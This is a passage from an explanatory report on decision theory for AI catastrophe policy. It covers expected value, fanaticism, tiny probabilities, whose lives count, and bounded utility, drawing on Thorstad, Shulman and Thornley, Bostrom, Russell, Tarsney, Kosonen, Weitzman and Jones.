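The risk may not stay high, however. The astronomer Carl Sagan thought that a civilization becomes able to destroy itself before it learns to control its technology, but that if it survives this "time of perils", it might be safe for a very long time. Thorstad calculates that if the risk is 20% in this century and the next, and 0.1% per century after that, a 10% cut in this century's risk is worth 16 centuries of human life. If the later risk is 0.01%, the cut is worth 160 centuries. But if the dangerous period lasts 50 centuries, the cut is worth only a tenth of a century, because humanity will almost certainly die out before reaching safety.

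Thorstad doubts that safety will come soon. Greater wisdom might help, but nobody has explained how it would make the risk hundreds of times smaller. Colonies on other planets would protect humanity against asteroids, but probably not against a hostile superintelligence, which could follow people to Mars. Thorstad leaves aside the argument that advanced AI could itself end the dangerous period, such as by helping a single authority manage every other risk. This is a large omission for warnings about AI, because the technology that creates the danger might also determine how safe the survivors are.

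Defenders of the larger estimates can accept most of these doubts, because they need only a small chance that the future will be long and safe. Suppose there is a 99% chance that the risk stays at 20% per century forever, and a 1% chance that it falls to 0.01% per century after two centuries. The 10% cut is then worth about 1.7 centuries in expectation, of which 1.6 come from the unlikely safe future. If the risk in the safe future is one in a million per century, the expected value rises to about 160 centuries. Only someone almost certain that no such future is possible would arrive at Thorstad's modest figure.

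Uncertainty about very large numbers tends to raise their average in the same way. Suppose an official's best guess is that there will be 10¹⁶ future people, but the true number is equally likely to be ten times higher or ten times lower. The average of 10¹⁵ and 10¹⁷ is about 5 × 10¹⁶, five times the best guess. If the number could be a thousand times higher or lower, the average is 500 times the best guess. The high possibility raises the average far more than the low one can reduce it, because the number of people cannot fall below zero. The expected stakes therefore grow as the official becomes less sure of the estimate.

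Karnofsky's shrinkage has the opposite effect, because it discounts extreme estimates as likely mistakes. Estimates of 10¹⁶ or more lives come from very simple models, which assume that surviving one century has a predictable effect on the next billion years. More detailed models usually give smaller numbers. But shrinking the estimate by a factor of a million still leaves ten billion lives. A small chance that the simple model is right can also restore most of the original figure, which gives the argument the same form as the mugger's offer to Pascal.

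### Shulman and Thornley's proposal

Shulman and Thornley think democratic governments should avoid this argument altogether. They object that it "overshoots", because it would justify extreme sacrifices by the present generation for minuscule reductions in risk. A government that followed it might cut pensions and medical care to pay for sealed underground colonies whose residents would train to rebuild civilization. It might also pay scientists large salaries to stay away from slightly risky research. Voters would remove such a government, so Shulman and Thornley propose that governments use ordinary cost-benefit analysis, based on what living citizens would pay.

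Shulman and Thornley argue that this would still justify governments spending much more than they do now. Their example is a package of American measures against nuclear war, engineered pandemics and AI disasters, costing less than $400 billion over ten years. They assume that it would lower the probability of a catastrophe that kills at least five billion people by 0.1 percentage points. Since such a catastrophe would kill at least five in every nine people, the package would save about 181,500 American lives in expectation. At $7 million per life, the lowest official figure, those lives are worth $1.27 trillion. They then discount this at 7% a year for ten years, because regulators give less weight to later benefits, and get $646 billion. About 80% of the benefit would go to Americans already alive.

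The result depends on the assumed 0.1-percentage-point reduction in risk. Shulman and Thornley defend this figure by asking the reader to imagine a large set of worlds that all fit the present evidence, and claiming that the package would prevent a catastrophe in at least one in 1,000 of them. They call this a low bar, and their own best guess is five times higher. But their assumption implies about thirty times as much risk reduction per dollar as a year's GDP buys in Jones's baseline case, and neither figure was measured. If the package lowered the risk by less than about 0.06 percentage points, it would fail even this test. AI also accounts for little of the cost, at most $10 billion for safety and governance research. The calculation therefore does not directly support a training halt, which would cost far more and might work less well.

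Shulman and Thornley expect that a government using only ordinary cost-benefit analysis would miss few chances to prevent extinction. The most effective measures would pass that analysis, and additional measures often overlap with them. If two measures would each halve a 1% risk, the first removes half a percentage point and the second removes only a quarter of a point.

Future people can still count because living people care about them. If each American were willing to pay $5 a year to improve humanity's long-term prospects, the government could spend $1.65 billion a year on projects such as refuges, which would save few living people but could allow civilization to recover. People who care more about the distant future may persuade their fellow citizens to pay more, but Shulman and Thornley ask them not to lobby for spending beyond what citizens would accept.

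### Whether leaving out future people is principled

Officials who want to dismiss an AI warning might find this proposal convenient, because it reduces the stakes from 10¹⁶ lives to eight billion and the people it leaves out cannot object. The limit is principled only if its justification doesn't depend on the result it gives and officials keep to it even when they dislike that result.

Shulman and Thornley do have such a justification. Citizens pay for the measures and live under them, so a democratic government needs their consent, whether the danger is AI or a pandemic. This argument leaves open how much future people matter morally. It also has the uncomfortable consequence that living citizens could agree to leave their descendants a much more dangerous world. And the 2019 survey suggests that citizens' concern for the future depends heavily on how they are asked about it, which makes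 their willingness to pay a rather unstable limit.

Counting only people now alive can favor faster AI development. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, compares building superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human) to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition, since everyone now alive will eventually die and superintelligence might cure aging. Bostrom concludes that, from the standpoint of existing people, "even high catastrophe probabilities are often worth accepting". In the simplest version of the argument, going ahead raises average life expectancy as long as the chance of catastrophe is below about 97%, because a 3% chance of living another 1,400 years is worth 42 expected years, slightly more than a certain 40.

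In *Full speed ahead*, the mathematician Olle Häggström calls the case for acceleration abhorrent in present circumstances. Bostrom doesn't claim that the existing-people view is correct, and wrote in an online discussion of his paper that it might form one part of a more plausible view. The paper's more complicated models allow for safety progress and for extra years of life mattering less as they accumulate. But officials who ignore future people when a safety measure looks expensive cannot consistently count them when a company argues that delay will deprive its customers of centuries of life.

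Bostrom's example also shows that leaving out future people doesn't limit how large the stakes can be. The mugger in the 2009 dialogue promised the extra days of life to Pascal, who was already alive. Ordinary cost-benefit analysis limits the sums by setting a fixed price on a statistical life. At $10 million each, the deaths of all eight billion people would be a loss of $80 quadrillion, and reducing the probability of that loss by one in a billion would be worth $80 million. If a company claimed that its AI would let people live for a million years, it could argue that each life is now worth far more than $10 million. The need for citizens' consent would not rule out that argument, because the citizens themselves stand to gain.

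## Why tiny probabilities can dominate a decision, and what it costs to stop them

Forecasters cannot put the probability of an AI catastrophe at zero, and deciding whose lives to count does not firmly limit the stakes. To keep remote possibilities from settling every decision, a government has to limit their influence through the rule it uses to combine probability and stakes. Expected value sets no such limit, and philosophers have spent the past few years working out the consequences of adding one.

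### Fanaticism for gains and for losses

Fanaticism about gains is the view that for any sure gain *x* and any probability *p* above zero, some finite gain *y* is so large that a chance *p* of *y* is better than *x* for certain. Fanaticism about losses is the view that for any sure loss *x* and any probability *p* above zero, some finite loss *y* is so large that accepting *x* is better than running a risk *p* of *y*.

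A government warned about AI acceleration faces the loss version of this problem, because it has to decide whether to accept a certain loss to avoid a small risk of a much worse one. In moderation, accepting the loss is ordinary prudence. Russell (2021), in *On Two Arguments for Fanaticism*, describes a woman with a slight cough, probably an allergy, who misses her mother's birthday party because the cough might be Covid-19 and her grandfather will be there. She has probably disappointed her mother for nothing, but few people would criticize her. Many people find even fanaticism easier to accept for losses than for gains, although the formal arguments are the same for both.

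Someone names the cost and the probability first, and only then looks for a catastrophe bad enough to justify that cost at that probability. Fanaticism therefore implies that some possible catastrophe would justify a training halt at odds of one in a trillion, but not that human extinction would. A fanatical official can still reject a halt because the catastrophe isn't bad enough to justify the cost at the given probability, but not merely because the probability is tiny.

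Anti-fanaticism, the opposite requirement, holds that some sacrifice is so great, and some probability so small, that nobody should make that sacrifice to avoid that probability of a catastrophe, no matter how large the catastrophe is. Tarsney points out in *Against Anti-Fanaticism* (2023) that an argument against one of these theses is not automatically an argument for the other, because both attitudes may be reasonable.

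### Fifty thousand small trades

The simplest argument for fanaticism proceeds in small steps. Beckstead and Thomas (2023), in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, imagine that God gives a dying person a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket that gives ten years but has only a 99.9% chance of working. The person accepts, and the devil keeps offering trades, each of which multiplies the years by ten and cuts the chance of getting them by a thousandth.

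| Trades made | Years of happy life | Chance of getting them |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | Certain |
| 1 | 10 | 99.9% |
| 1,000 | 10¹⁰⁰⁰ | 37% |
| 10,000 | 10¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ | About 1 in 22,000 |
| 50,000 | 10⁵⁰⁰⁰⁰ | Less than 1 in 10²¹ |

After 50,000 trades the person is almost certain to die that night. Every trade looked like a clear improvement, yet hardly anyone thinks the last ticket is better than the first.

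The same thing happens with losses. A 99.9% chance of 10,000 deaths seems worse than 1,000 deaths for certain, and a 99.8% chance of 100,000 deaths seems worse still. Anyone who keeps agreeing as the probability falls and the death toll rises will end up preferring 1,000 certain deaths to a tiny chance of an immense number of deaths.

At this rate, however, a sequence that starts from 1,000 deaths exceeds the eight billion people now alive by the seventh step, when the probability is still above 99%. Even Bostrom's estimate of 10⁵² future lives allows only 49 steps, which bring the probability down to 95%. To get from certainty to one in a billion in 49 steps, the probability has to fall by about a third with each tenfold increase in deaths. Most people would probably still call each step a change for the worse. With 10¹⁶ lives at stake, the probability has to fall by about four-fifths at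 each step, and the intuition that each step is worse is much weaker. The argument is strongest when there is no limit to what could be lost, and it has less force against an official considering a catastrophe of a fixed size.

Beckstead and Thomas show that the argument doesn't depend on the devil's particular numbers. Suppose that a slightly smaller chance of a sufficiently larger gain is always better. Then a chain of improvements leads from any sure gain to a gamble whose chance of winning is as small as we like, provided it is above zero. Suppose also that "better than" is transitive, so that if A is better than B and B is better than C, A is better than C. The gamble at the end of the chain is then better than the sure gain, and fanaticism follows. A theory that rejects this conclusion must reject one of the two assumptions, so every theory is reckless (their word for fanatical), timid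 (it rejects the first assumption) or non-transitive.

A timid theory implies that at some point in the chain, no increase in the gain can make up for a tiny drop in its probability. For a government concerned with losses, this could mean treating a 0.1% risk of one disaster as no better than a 0.0999% risk of a disaster a billion times larger. The two usual ways to limit fanaticism, capping utility and ignoring small probabilities, are both timid in this sense. A non-transitive theory lets someone prefer each ticket to the one before and also prefer the first ticket to the last. Such a person would pay a small fee for every trade, then another to get the first ticket back, and end up with the same ticket and less money.

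*In Defence of Moderation* (Barrett, 2024) argues that timidity is much less strange than it looks. The word "heap" has no sharp boundary, so removing one grain of sand never seems to stop a heap from being a heap, even though a single grain is clearly not one. In the same way, no single small cut seems to make a probability that matters negligible, although some probabilities clearly matter and others clearly don't. This fits how most people react to the devil. They like the early trades, dislike the final result and cannot find the trade where things went wrong. It also explains why exact thresholds, such as the one in 144,768 that Condorcet suggested in 1785, look faintly ridiculous.

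Even with a vague boundary, a government that follows Barrett must still, somewhere in the gray area, refuse a trade that looks just like the one it accepted before. Another government could reasonably have stopped earlier or later.

### An argument from ancient history

Wilkinson's *In defence of fanaticism* makes the most determined case for fanaticism and concludes that "the cure is worse than the disease". Barrett replies that "few cures could be worse than this disease". Wilkinson admits that fanaticism seems absurd but doubts that people's feelings about small probabilities are very reliable. In one study, mock jurors were as willing to convict on fingerprint evidence with a one in 100 chance of a false match as on evidence with a one in a million chance. In another, people would pay nothing to insure against a 1% chance of a catastrophic loss. Barrett answers that the objection to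 fanaticism gets stronger the longer one thinks about it.

Wilkinson thinks that multiplying the number of lives at stake in both options by the same amount should not change a decision, because the thousandth life is worth as much as the first. Suppose an official would give up the certainty of saving one life for a one-in-a-million chance of saving some vast number, but would not give up the certainty of saving 1,000 lives for the same chance of saving any number at all. If both numbers of lives in the first choice were multiplied by 1,000, the official would refuse the trade they had accepted. The official could restore consistency by refusing to give up even the smallest benefit for such a chance. But then, for some pair of almost identical probabilities, the official would not exchange a trivial benefit at the higher probability for an enormous benefit at the lower one.

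A critic can agree that all lives have equal value and still say that the scale of a loss matters when risks are involved. Someone may care mainly about the chance of an acceptable overall outcome, and losing one life reduces that chance much less than losing a thousand does.

Wilkinson's main argument is harder to answer. Suppose an official can either save 1,000 lives for certain or take a one-in-a-million chance of saving an immense number. The official is not a fanatic, so does not consider the gamble better, however large that number is. Suppose the official is also unsure how good or bad people's lives were in the Indus Valley civilization between about 3300 and 1300 BCE, because archaeologists know rather little about them. The choice cannot affect those lives, but they are part of the total value of everything that ever happens. The official is so unsure about them that this total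 could be higher or lower by the equivalent of billions of lives.

Saving 1,000 lives brings the total up to a given level only if it would otherwise fall short by 1,000 lives or fewer. The gamble can make up a shortfall of any size, provided that it pays off and the prize is large enough. If the uncertainty is spread widely enough, a shortfall of 1,000 or fewer is less than a millionth as likely as a shortfall of any size, so the gamble offers the better chance of reaching that level. If very high and very low totals are also likely enough, the same is true of every level at once.

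The gamble now stochastically dominates the safe option, meaning that it gives a better chance of reaching every level of value. Almost everyone agrees that one should choose such an option. So the official must now prefer the gamble, despite having thought it no better when considering it alone.

But the official could spend years excavating to learn exactly how well the people of the Indus Valley lived. Whatever the answer, it would add the same fixed amount to both options, and the official would again consider the gamble no better. An official who rejects fanaticism therefore prefers the gamble today while knowing that they would lose this preference after the research, whatever it found. Wilkinson thinks accepting fanaticism would be less absurd.

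The argument relies on two further principles besides stochastic dominance. The first is that a known, fixed amount of value in the distant past should not affect a choice today. A critic could deny this, but then the best policy for AI might depend on how happy the ancient Egyptians were. The second is that if the gamble would be no better whatever the answer to some question, it is no better before one knows the answer. A critic would do better to reject this second principle, because fanatics cannot accept it either.

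### A game that is better than all its prizes

An eighteenth-century puzzle, the St Petersburg game, shows why tiny probabilities can dominate a decision. Someone flips a coin until it lands tails. The game saves two lives if that happens on the first flip, four if it happens on the second, eight if it happens on the third, and so on. The probabilities of these results are a half, a quarter, an eighth, and so on, so each result adds one life to the expected value. There are infinitely many possible results, so the expected value is infinite. Anyone who maximizes expected lives saved must therefore prefer the game to saving any fixed number of lives, including every number the game could save.

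This doesn't depend on expected value. Russell explains that any fanatic faces such games, because the prizes can grow fast enough that the small chance of each one is better than getting the previous one for certain. The whole game is then better than any of its prizes.

Such a preference can lead to a needlessly bad result. Suppose a rescue agency must choose between two programs whose results depend on when a blue coin first lands tails. The smaller program saves 4 lives if that happens on the first flip, 8 on the second, 16 on the third, and so on. The larger program saves twice as many in every case. But if the agency picks the larger program, it will see the result and can then exchange it for a game with a green coin, which saves 2 lives, 4 lives, 8 lives, and so on.

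A fanatical agency will want to exchange whatever the larger program achieves for the green game, because it ranks the green game above any fixed number of lives. The agency can foresee that choosing the larger program would mean ending up with the green game, which it ranks below the smaller program. So it picks the smaller program and saves half as many lives as it would have saved by choosing the larger one and keeping the result.

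The same problem can arise with losses. A fanatical agency would accept any known death toll to avoid a danger whose possible tolls keep doubling like this. A similar series of offers would lead it to choose a danger twice as deadly as the one it needed to face.

A fanatic could promise in advance not to exchange the result, but keeping the promise would mean turning down an option that the fanatic then considers better. A more convincing reply is that nobody can avoid every trap in a game with infinitely many possible results. The trap does show that fanaticism cannot safely guide every conceivable choice, but it hardly shows that a fanatical government would mishandle AI, because no government will ever be offered a St Petersburg game. Even so, Russell thinks it would be a mistake to dismiss infinite cases as brainteasers, because for all anyone knows there is no upper limit to how many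 lives the universe might contain.

The blue and green coins also undermine Wilkinson's argument. Before anyone flips a coin, the agency prefers the smaller blue program to the green game because the blue program offers better chances at every level. But the agency knows that it will prefer the green game once it sees the blue result, whatever that result is. The fanatic therefore has the kind of preference that Wilkinson found absurd, one it would abandon no matter what it learned. Russell proves that the principles behind Wilkinson's argument cannot all be true.

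Beckstead and Thomas make a similar argument with distant galaxies. If one option is better than another here, it seems that it should still be better when something the choice doesn't affect is happening far away. Russell shows that this can fail too. He considers two games that each save one life fewer than the St Petersburg game at every level, so 1, 3, 7 and so on. Each is worse than the original, but an extra coin can link them so that one saves a single life whenever the other saves more. If one is played here and the other in a distant galaxy, together they always save exactly as many lives as two copies of the original game, so replacing each with the better original saves no additional lives.

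### A million reasonable approvals

Tarsney argues that a firm rule against acting on tiny probabilities, which a government might adopt to avoid these problems, leads to even worse ones if it is broad enough to be useful.

Few real decisions are between a certain outcome and a single remote possibility. In the earlier audit example, the reduction in risk was tiny, but the baseline risk was not. A government that doesn't want tiny probabilities to dominate its decisions therefore needs a rule that a large enough sure benefit always outweighs a small enough change in the probability of a catastrophe, however bad the catastrophe is and however likely it was before.

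Suppose a ministry decides that saving 1,000 lives for certain always outweighs an additional one-in-a-million chance of disaster. Its analysts divide the future into a million equally likely scenarios. The first project would save 1,000 lives in every scenario, but in scenario 1 it would also cause a disaster that kills two billion people. The ministry follows its rule and approves the project. The next project would save another 1,000 lives in every scenario and cause the same disaster in scenario 2, and the ministry approves it too.

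After a million approvals, the projects save a billion lives and kill two billion people in every scenario. By following its rule, the ministry has guaranteed a net loss of a billion lives. It would have preferred to approve nothing, yet it considered each project an improvement on what came before, so its preferences are circular.

Tarsney proves from very weak assumptions that every rule of this general kind leads to such a circle. The assumptions are that any outcome could be a little better or worse, that a better outcome for certain is preferable to a worse one for certain, and that preferences should not run in circles. The main defense of these rules is that the circle can be extremely long. Someone who ignores only differences below one in 10¹⁵ can avoid any circle of fewer than 10¹⁵ steps, which is more decisions than anyone will ever face. Tarsney still thinks this is too serious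 a flaw to accept.

For a public body, the length of the circle depends on how large a difference in probability its rule ignores. If the rule ignores differences of up to one in 1,000, a thousand approvals are enough to complete the circle. Real risks would overlap rather than each covering a separate scenario, but a thousand independent risks of one in 1,000 still give a 63% chance of at least one disaster. A regulator that approves many AI systems in separate decisions could easily reach such a number, and each approval would look harmless.

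The version of moderation Barrett finds most attractive ignores tiny probabilities that one's own choice will make an enormous difference. It has this problem too, because a ministry that followed it would approve each project if it compared that project only with the current situation. Barrett's general answer to objections about consistency is that fanatics have nearly identical troubles, which is a fair defense against fanatics but doesn't help the ministry.

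### The attitudes that remain

Russell concludes that every consistent view is "very strange" and is not confident in any of them. Fanatics have to prefer some gambles to every prize those gambles could yield. Those who reject fanaticism can keep the principle that foreseeable discoveries should not change one's mind, but then they have to accept either that facts about ancient Egypt can affect which policy is best today, or that a galaxy can run out of room for further value, so that nothing added there could make up for a large loss elsewhere. One can also leave many gambles unranked, neither better nor worse than the safe option nor equally good, but then decision theory gives no guidance in just the cases where people want it.

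Tarsney's 2023 paper recommended a middle position to people who dislike fanaticism, and Tarsney defended it at length in 2026. On this view, rationality rules out two extremes. One is a willingness to accept any sacrifice to avoid any probability of a sufficiently large catastrophe, which leads into the St Petersburg trap. The other is the ministry's general rule, which leads in a circle. Between these extremes, a reasonable person may give remote catastrophes a great deal of weight or very little. One way to set that weight is to cap utility, either so high that the cap never matters in practice or low enough that it often does. A person may also have no settled preference between a certain loss and a remote catastrophe.

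An agency with no settled preference between two policies can make a series of choices that leaves it worse off. Suppose it cannot say whether a six-month training halt is better or worse than a reporting duty, and it turns down the halt. A year later it considers replacing the reporting duty with another six-month halt, which would cost a billion dollars more than the first and be no safer. If the agency still has no preference between halts and reporting, it might agree, and end up with a worse version of the halt it refused. Tarsney's solution requires a rational agent who turns down the first halt to intend not to accept the worse one later.

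An agency can follow this advice only if it records what it has refused and why. But Tarsney allows people to change their minds, so a newly elected government might still choose the more expensive halt without anyone having acted irrationally.

Within these limits, a public agency is free to decide how much weight to give a remote catastrophe. A company cannot show by logic alone that the agency must act on a minuscule risk and halt the company's rivals, or that it must ignore the risk and spare the company an audit. The agency cannot claim that rationality left it no choice either, so it has to give other reasons for the limit it sets.

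The agency may have less freedom than it seems. Tarsney argues that the uncertainty in Wilkinson's story is real, since nobody knows how good or bad the lives of all past people and animals were, and the total could easily differ by the equivalent of billions of human lives. For anyone who counts all of those lives, stochastic dominance can require acting on a small probability of success. Roughly, it does so when that probability exceeds the certain loss divided by the spread of the uncertainty. If the spread is ten billion lives, a measure certain to lose 1,000 lives becomes obligatory once it lowers the risk of a vast enough catastrophe by more than about one in ten million. The agency may still refuse measures that lower the risk by less, however high the stakes.

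The audits that reduced the risk by one in 100,000 would pass this test easily, even if 1,000 people died as a result. But the calculation applies only to a body that counts the value of every life that has ever existed. An agency that answers only for its living citizens is much less uncertain about the total value it counts, so a risk reduction has to be larger before stochastic dominance can require the agency to act. Shulman and Thornley's proposal to count only what living citizens would pay for would therefore also leave an agency freer to reject policies that have only a tiny chance of preventing a catastrophe.

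## Bounded utility as a limit on the stakes

An agency can limit the weight of improbable catastrophes by capping its utility scale, so that no outcome counts for more than a fixed amount. It can still multiply probabilities by utilities, because a tiny probability times a capped loss is always small. This is the most orthodox way to avoid fanaticism, but the results depend heavily on where the agency sets the cap.

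### How a ceiling on losses works

One simple formula scores the loss of *L* lives as

1 − exp(−*L*/*k*),

where exp(−*L*/*k*) equals 1 when nobody dies and shrinks toward 0 as the losses grow. The score therefore starts at 0 and approaches 1, which is the ceiling. The constant *k* determines how soon the score levels off.

Suppose *k* is 10 billion. As long as losses are small compared with *k*, the score is almost proportional to the number of deaths, so 2,000 deaths count about twice as much as 1,000. Losing all eight billion people now alive scores about 0.55. Losing Bostrom's 10¹⁶ future lives scores almost exactly 1, which is less than twice as much for a loss over a million times larger.

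A thousand deaths score one in ten million. As long as a catastrophe is otherwise unlikely, a government that uses this formula will not accept 1,000 certain deaths to remove a risk much smaller than one in ten million, however bad the catastrophe would be. Lowering the probability of a catastrophe by *p* is worth at most about *p* × *k* lives, so a reduction of one in a billion is worth no more than about 10 lives.

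Kosonen (2022) points out in *Tiny Probabilities of Vast Value* that Pascal should still pay Bostrom's mugger a small amount if utility is bounded, because even a tiny chance of reaching the upper bound has some value. But once the promised reward is close to that bound, the mugger can't get much more money by promising more. If the mugger came back every day with the same offer, Pascal might still eventually lose all his money.

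A ceiling is less ad hoc than it may appear. Decision theorists usually justify expected utility with a few rules for consistent preferences, and Kosonen explains why one of them, continuity, requires a bounded scale. Applied to losses, continuity means that people should accept a small enough chance of something terrible to avoid a minor accident. Without a limit on how bad outcomes can be, one can construct a St Petersburg game of ever larger disasters whose expected utility is infinitely bad. Any chance of having to play that game, however small, would also be infinitely bad, so nobody should accept it to avoid the accident, which violates continuity.

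### Weitzman's dismal theorem

Climate economists faced the same problem. Weitzman (2009), in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, estimated very roughly that if governments acted only gradually, there was a 5% chance of more than 10°C of warming within about two centuries and a 1% chance of more than 20°C. Weitzman was troubled that nobody knew how quickly the probabilities fell for even greater warming. If they fall slowly, the distribution has a "fat tail", which Weitzman argued experience cannot rule out because people have observed so few extreme events.

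In many economic models, utility falls without limit as consumption approaches zero. If the distribution of outcomes also has a fat tail, the expected benefit of setting aside a little more for the future can be infinite. Phillips-Robins notes that this result, known as the dismal theorem, implies when taken literally that society should spend almost its whole GDP to prevent a possible catastrophe.

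A simplified example shows how the expected loss can become infinite. Suppose consumption has a one in two chance of falling to half of today's level, a one in four chance of falling to a quarter, a one in eight chance of falling to an eighth, and so on, and each further halving quadruples the loss. If the fall to half is a loss of 4 units, these possibilities add 2, 4, 8 and so on to the expected loss, which is therefore infinite. If each further halving were only a tenth as likely as the one before, the sum would be finite.

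The standard reply is that extinction is a finite loss. Halving consumption ten times would leave people with about a thousandth of what they consume today, and they would starve long before that. The value of a statistical life also implies that people don't treat their own deaths as infinitely bad. Phillips-Robins therefore puts the lower limit of utility at human extinction, although some people would consider a future full of suffering even worse.

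Weitzman also made the loss finite by adding a parameter that resembles the value of a statistical life. It represents how much consumption society would give up to reduce the risk of its own extinction. The recommended policy then depends on the size of this parameter, which Weitzman could only describe as presumably very big. In the example, the same evidence gives an expected loss of about 3,000 units if outcomes stop getting worse after ten halvings, and about three million if they stop after twenty.

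Nordhaus (2010) emphasized that the theorem holds only under limited conditions on uncertainty and risk aversion. Weitzman (2009), in *Reactions to the Nordhaus Critique*, had answered earlier criticism from Nordhaus by arguing that conventional climate models are fragile too. Modelers choose a formula that fits the damage from small temperature rises and extend it to large ones, but many formulas fit the small rises equally well and imply enormously different losses at high temperatures. A model may therefore give moderate results only because its author picked a convenient formula.

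### Jones's model of growth and extinction

A ceiling can also apply to gains, and then it makes society more cautious about AI. Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, a companion to the later paper on safety spending, asks how much extinction risk people should accept in exchange for faster economic growth. The utility of a year of life in the model is

*u*(*c*) = *ū* + *c*¹⁻ᵞ/(1 − γ),

where *c* is consumption, with today's American average set at 1, and death has a utility of 0. The parameter γ measures how quickly additional consumption loses its value. If γ is above 1, utility can never exceed *ū*, even with infinite consumption. If γ equals 1, Jones uses a logarithm instead, and utility rises forever, though ever more slowly.

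Jones sets *ū* using the value of a statistical life. If that value is $10 million for someone with forty years left, a year of life is worth $250,000, or about six times annual consumption of $40,000. With γ at 2, the utility of a year is 7 − 1/*c*, where *c* is consumption as a multiple of today's. A year of life today therefore has a utility of 6. A tenfold rise in consumption would increase that to 6.9, and no further rise could take it above 7.

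In the simplest version of the model, society can run a powerful AI for as long as it likes. Each year of use raises consumption by 10% and carries a 1% risk of extinction. Society should stop when a year of life is worth ten times annual consumption, because the 1% risk of extinction then cancels out the benefit of 10% growth. With logarithmic utility, society stops after 40 years. Consumption rises 55-fold over that time, but there is a one in three chance that everyone dies before the end of it. When γ is 2, society stops after four and a half years, with consumption up 57% and a 4% cumulative risk of extinction. If the annual risk were 2%, society should never switch the AI on in either case.

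Jones then considers an AI that would either kill everyone at once or immediately provide infinite consumption. With logarithmic utility, people should accept any risk short of certain death, which Jones finds unappealing. With γ at 2, the AI can only raise utility from 6 to its ceiling of 7. If consumption would otherwise stay at today's level, people should accept a risk of up to one in seven. But ordinary growth of 2% a year would gradually bring them closer to the ceiling anyway, which halves the acceptable risk to 7.1%. With the same growth and γ at 3, the acceptable risk is 2.6%. An AI that instead raised growth to 10% a year would justify risks of 4.9% with γ at 2 and 1.9% with γ at 3, so infinite wealth is worth only slightly more than fast growth.

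This ceiling limits how much utility a person can get in a year, but not how many years people live or how many people there are. If the AI that brings infinite consumption also halves the death rate, raising life expectancy from 100 to 200 years, the acceptable risk with γ at 2 rises from 7.1% to 30%. If society also gives much more weight to the future, the acceptable risk exceeds 90%. The ceiling does not limit the stakes of extinction either, because the model adds up the utility of everyone who would have lived. To limit those stakes, an official needs a ceiling on total utility.

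### Gambling near the limit

Once a loss scores near the limit, a larger loss scores hardly any worse, so almost any gamble to avoid it looks worthwhile. Suppose a government expects a disaster that will certainly kill 40 billion people, most of them in future generations. With *k* at 10 billion, that loss scores 0.982. An untested countermeasure has a 2% chance of preventing the disaster and a 98% chance of raising the toll to 10¹⁶. Its expected score is 0.98, which is slightly better, so by this measure the government should try it, even though it will almost certainly make the loss 250,000 times larger. A government convinced that a rival was about to release a disastrous AI could use the same reasoning to justify releasing a dangerous one of its own first.

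Beckstead and Thomas consider such recklessness about terrible outcomes even less plausible than extreme caution about good ones. In an example from Kosonen, someone chooses between two plans that each depend on a coin flip. Under the first, heads creates a vast number of unhappy lives and tails gives one person a lollipop. Under the second, heads creates a much larger number of unhappy lives and tails gives two people lollipops. If the formula counts unhappy lives instead of deaths, a trillion of them score within 10⁻⁴³ of the maximum. Multiplying their number by ten thousand barely changes the score, so the second plan ranks higher because of the extra lollipop.

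These examples involve losses much larger than *k*. If only the eight billion people now alive count and *k* is 10 billion, the last death still counts about 45% as much as the first, which avoids the most absurd results. However, using the formula can still lead to choosing a policy that is worse for everyone.

### Policies that are worse for everyone

Suppose a government must choose between a disaster and a gamble. The disaster will certainly kill 800 million of the world's eight billion people, and nobody can know in advance who they will be. The gamble has an 11% chance of killing everyone and otherwise harms nobody. Each person has a 10% chance of dying in the disaster and an 11% chance in the gamble, so people who care only about their own survival would prefer the disaster. But the disaster scores 0.077 and the gamble 0.061, so the formula favors the gamble, and would do so until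 the chance of extinction reached almost 14%.

Jones's model treats a 10% chance of extinction as no worse than the certain death of 10% of the population, though Jones acknowledges that many people think extinction is worse. A ceiling on losses departs further from their view by making extinction count for even less.

Kosonen proves that no choice of formula can avoid such conflicts if total well-being has no limit. In the proof, a person called Alice can take an even bet that would raise or lower her well-being by the same amount and affect nobody else. If society considered the bet at least as good as refusing it, however much well-being existed in the rest of the world, each additional unit of well-being would have to add at least as much utility as the one before, and utility would rise without limit. If society always considered the bet no better than refusing it, utility would fall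 without limit as total well-being declined.

A scale with both a ceiling and a floor must therefore rank taking the bet above refusing it at some levels of total well-being and below refusing it at others. But whether the bet is good for Alice doesn't depend on how well strangers are doing, so at some level society's ranking will go against her interests even though the bet affects nobody else.

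This result is especially awkward for utilitarians. One of their best-known arguments, by the economist John Harsanyi, starts from the principle that an option is better overall if it is better for some people and at least as good for everyone else. He showed that if society and its members all maximize expected utility, this principle requires society to add up individual utilities. With no limit on the number of people, the sum has no limit either. Kosonen doesn't conclude that governments should ignore small probabilities instead, because that can also lead to choices that are worse for everyone.

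### When tiny probabilities still win

A ceiling on gains can bring back the problem it was meant to solve. Beckstead and Thomas imagine a utopia whose historians are almost certain that past generations also lived well, but cannot rule out a conspiracy to hide a horrible past. One policy would modestly benefit everyone alive if the official history is true. Another would give a similar benefit to a few people, but only if the conspiracy theory is true. If the official history is true, the world's total value is already so close to the ceiling that helping everyone adds almost nothing. The second policy can therefore rank higher.

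The same thing can happen with extinction. Suppose an official scores a future containing *N* good lives as 1 − exp(−*N*/*k*), with *k* again at 10 billion. Immediate extinction scores 0, and a future with a trillion good lives scores within 10⁻⁴³ of 1. If that future is likely, a medicine that would save a million people in it adds less than 10⁻⁴³. Lowering the risk of extinction by one in 10⁴⁰ adds about 10⁻⁴⁰, so it ranks above the medicine, although nobody could detect such a small change in risk.

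The formula for lives lost avoids this result because it counts down from a good future, whereas the formula for good lives counts up from extinction. Counting down keeps ordinary deaths at almost their full weight as long as a catastrophe is unlikely. An official therefore has to justify where the scale starts as well as where the bound is set.

### Choosing a value for *k*

How much *k* matters depends on whose lives count. The table gives the approximate number of certain deaths a government would accept to lower the probability of extinction by one in a million, if extinction is otherwise unlikely.

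| Value of *k* | Counting 8 billion living people | Counting 10¹⁶ future lives |
|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 10 billion | 5,500 | 10,000 |
| 1 trillion | 8,000 | 1 million |
| No ceiling | 8,000 | 10 billion |

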